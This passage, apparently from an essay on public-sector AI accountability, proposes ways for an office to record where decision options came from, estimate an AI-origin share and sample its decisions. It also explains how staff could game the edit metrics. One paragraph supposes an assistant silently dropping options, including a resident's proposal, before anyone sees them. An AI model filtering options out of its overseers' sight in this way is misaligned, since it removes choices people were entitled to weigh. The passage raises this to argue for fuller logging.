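Suppose the official has the conversation about the backlog with a chatbot on her own phone on the bus. At work, she emails a colleague suggesting self-certification. The idea first appears in the office's files in her email, so the AI-origin share counts it as hers. NARA's definition doesn't help, because an agency hasn't necessarily "received" information on an outside platform such as ChatGPT until someone captures it in an agency system and uses it for official purposes.

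Whenever someone adds an option to the record, the office can ask where it came from and offer the answers "my own idea", "a colleague", "an AI system", "an outside document" and "don't know". It should ask the same day, since people forget the source of an idea within a week, and it shouldn't punish anyone for answering "an AI system". A ban on personal chatbots would probably make honest answers rarer.

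A "don't know" answer is useful because it shows how uncertain the total is. Of the example office's 200 decisions, 90 had an AI-origin option. If the source is unknown for 30 of the other 110, the AI share is between 45 percent (90 ÷ 200) and 60 percent (120 ÷ 200). If the office counted every unknown as human, it would publish 45 percent and hide this uncertainty.

In a meeting, someone may combine options from the AI system's list into a new one, such as allowing self-certification only for contractors who pay the fast-track fee. The note-taker should record this as a new option, link it to the two AI options behind it, and note the role of the person who combined them. PROV can express this directly because it allows one entity to derive from several others. Analysts can then choose how to divide the credit, and revise that choice later without asking anyone what happened. An AI-written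 summary of the meeting is a poor substitute for this record because it may include the final proposal but omit who suggested it.

The problem gets harder when AI agents draft for other agents. Suppose the official's assistant asks three other agents for ideas, receives twelve and shows her four. One of the eight it drops is a proposal to borrow reviewers from the neighboring county. A complete log of her conversation would not include it. The organization would therefore have to record every option that any agent generated, which ones reached a person, and which agent removed the others. It would have to do the same for options from people. If a resident had suggested borrowing reviewers and the assistant left that out of a summary of public comments, an AI would have removed a human proposal before anyone in the office saw it.

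Which of the four agents had the idea doesn't affect the AI-origin share, but it matters a great deal to an office that wants to fix a bad filter. Somebody may also ask months later for proof that the log is unaltered, which Help Net Security considers the weak point of ordinary logging. Digital signatures like those in agentdiff can reveal changes made after signing, but they can't show that the log was complete in the first place.

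### How much recording is worth the effort?

Software can fill in most of the record, but people have to enter who raised the issue, where outside ideas came from, why they chose an option and what the fallback was. If that takes three minutes per decision, 200 decisions would take ten hours a year. Comparing the 90 AI drafts with the adopted texts, to see whether the edits changed the decision, might take ten minutes each, or 15 hours in total. These times are guesses, but most offices could spare 25 hours a year. An agency that makes 20,000 similar decisions would need 2,500 hours.

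A random sample reduces the work, and it helps large organizations much more than small ones. If the true AI-origin share is 45 percent, the usual 95 percent margins of error are:

| Decisions per year | Decisions sampled | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | about 12 points either way |
| 200 | 100 | about 7 points either way |
| 20,000 | 400 | about 5 points either way |

The large agency can get a useful estimate by recording 2 percent of its decisions, which would take about 50 hours. The small office should record every decision, because sampling 50 would save less than 20 hours and could miss a rise from 45 to 55 percent. Large organizations should record all of their most consequential decisions and sample only the routine ones, since a random sample may miss the most consequential.

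An agency should choose which decisions to sample after they are made, so that people don't act differently because they know somebody will check. The software therefore has to record its part in every decision, because nobody can recover the order of a list later. Questions that only people can answer can wait until the agency draws its sample, if it does so within a day or two of the decision.

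### Edits made for the score

An official who knows her manager looks at edit distance can raise it without changing a memo's substance. She could replace "use" with "utilize" and "about" with "approximately" throughout, or ask a second chatbot to paraphrase the memo. If 80 of its 400 words change, the edit distance is 20 percent. The official in the sample record made a real decision when she halved the job limit, but her edit distance was 3 percent.

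The other two indicators are just as easy to manipulate. After reading the AI system's list, she could open a new chat and type "write a memo proposing self-certification". In that chat, the option first appears in her own prompt. To lower her first-option acceptance rate, she could ask for the same list again with her favourite in second place. Somebody would have to read a complete record to detect either trick.

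If managers praise departments with a lot of editing, even honest staff who would have left a good draft alone will find something to change. A target could also make decisions worse, because an official who has to reject one AI proposal in five will reject some good ones if fewer than one in five are bad.

An organization should not use the indicators as targets or attach bonuses, rankings or minimum rates to them. This is hard to avoid once the figures exist, because a manager can treat a published number as a target without saying so. Publishing figures for whole departments helps, as does treating a sudden change as a reason to read records. If the AI-origin share rises by ten points, an auditor could read twenty of the decisions behind it and ask whether the AI system got better, the mix of cases changed or people stopped proposing options. Reading the records also helps reviewers identify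 cosmetic edits, because they can see that the "utilize" edit left the substance unchanged while the $5,000 edit altered it.

Random option order is harder to manipulate, because neither the official nor the vendor controls which option comes first. But if the AI system ranks its options well, shuffling hides a useful ranking. The office can print each option's rank beside it, so that readers can still find the top-ranked option, and record rank and position separately.

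Shuffling also takes time to produce results in a small office. Suppose the example office shuffles 30 of its 150 lists and the director adopts an option from 18 of them. If position has no effect, she should pick the top option about 4.5 times on average. Picking it 15 times would be overwhelming evidence that position matters to her, but picking it seven times could easily be chance, and the office would have to keep shuffling for several years to find out.
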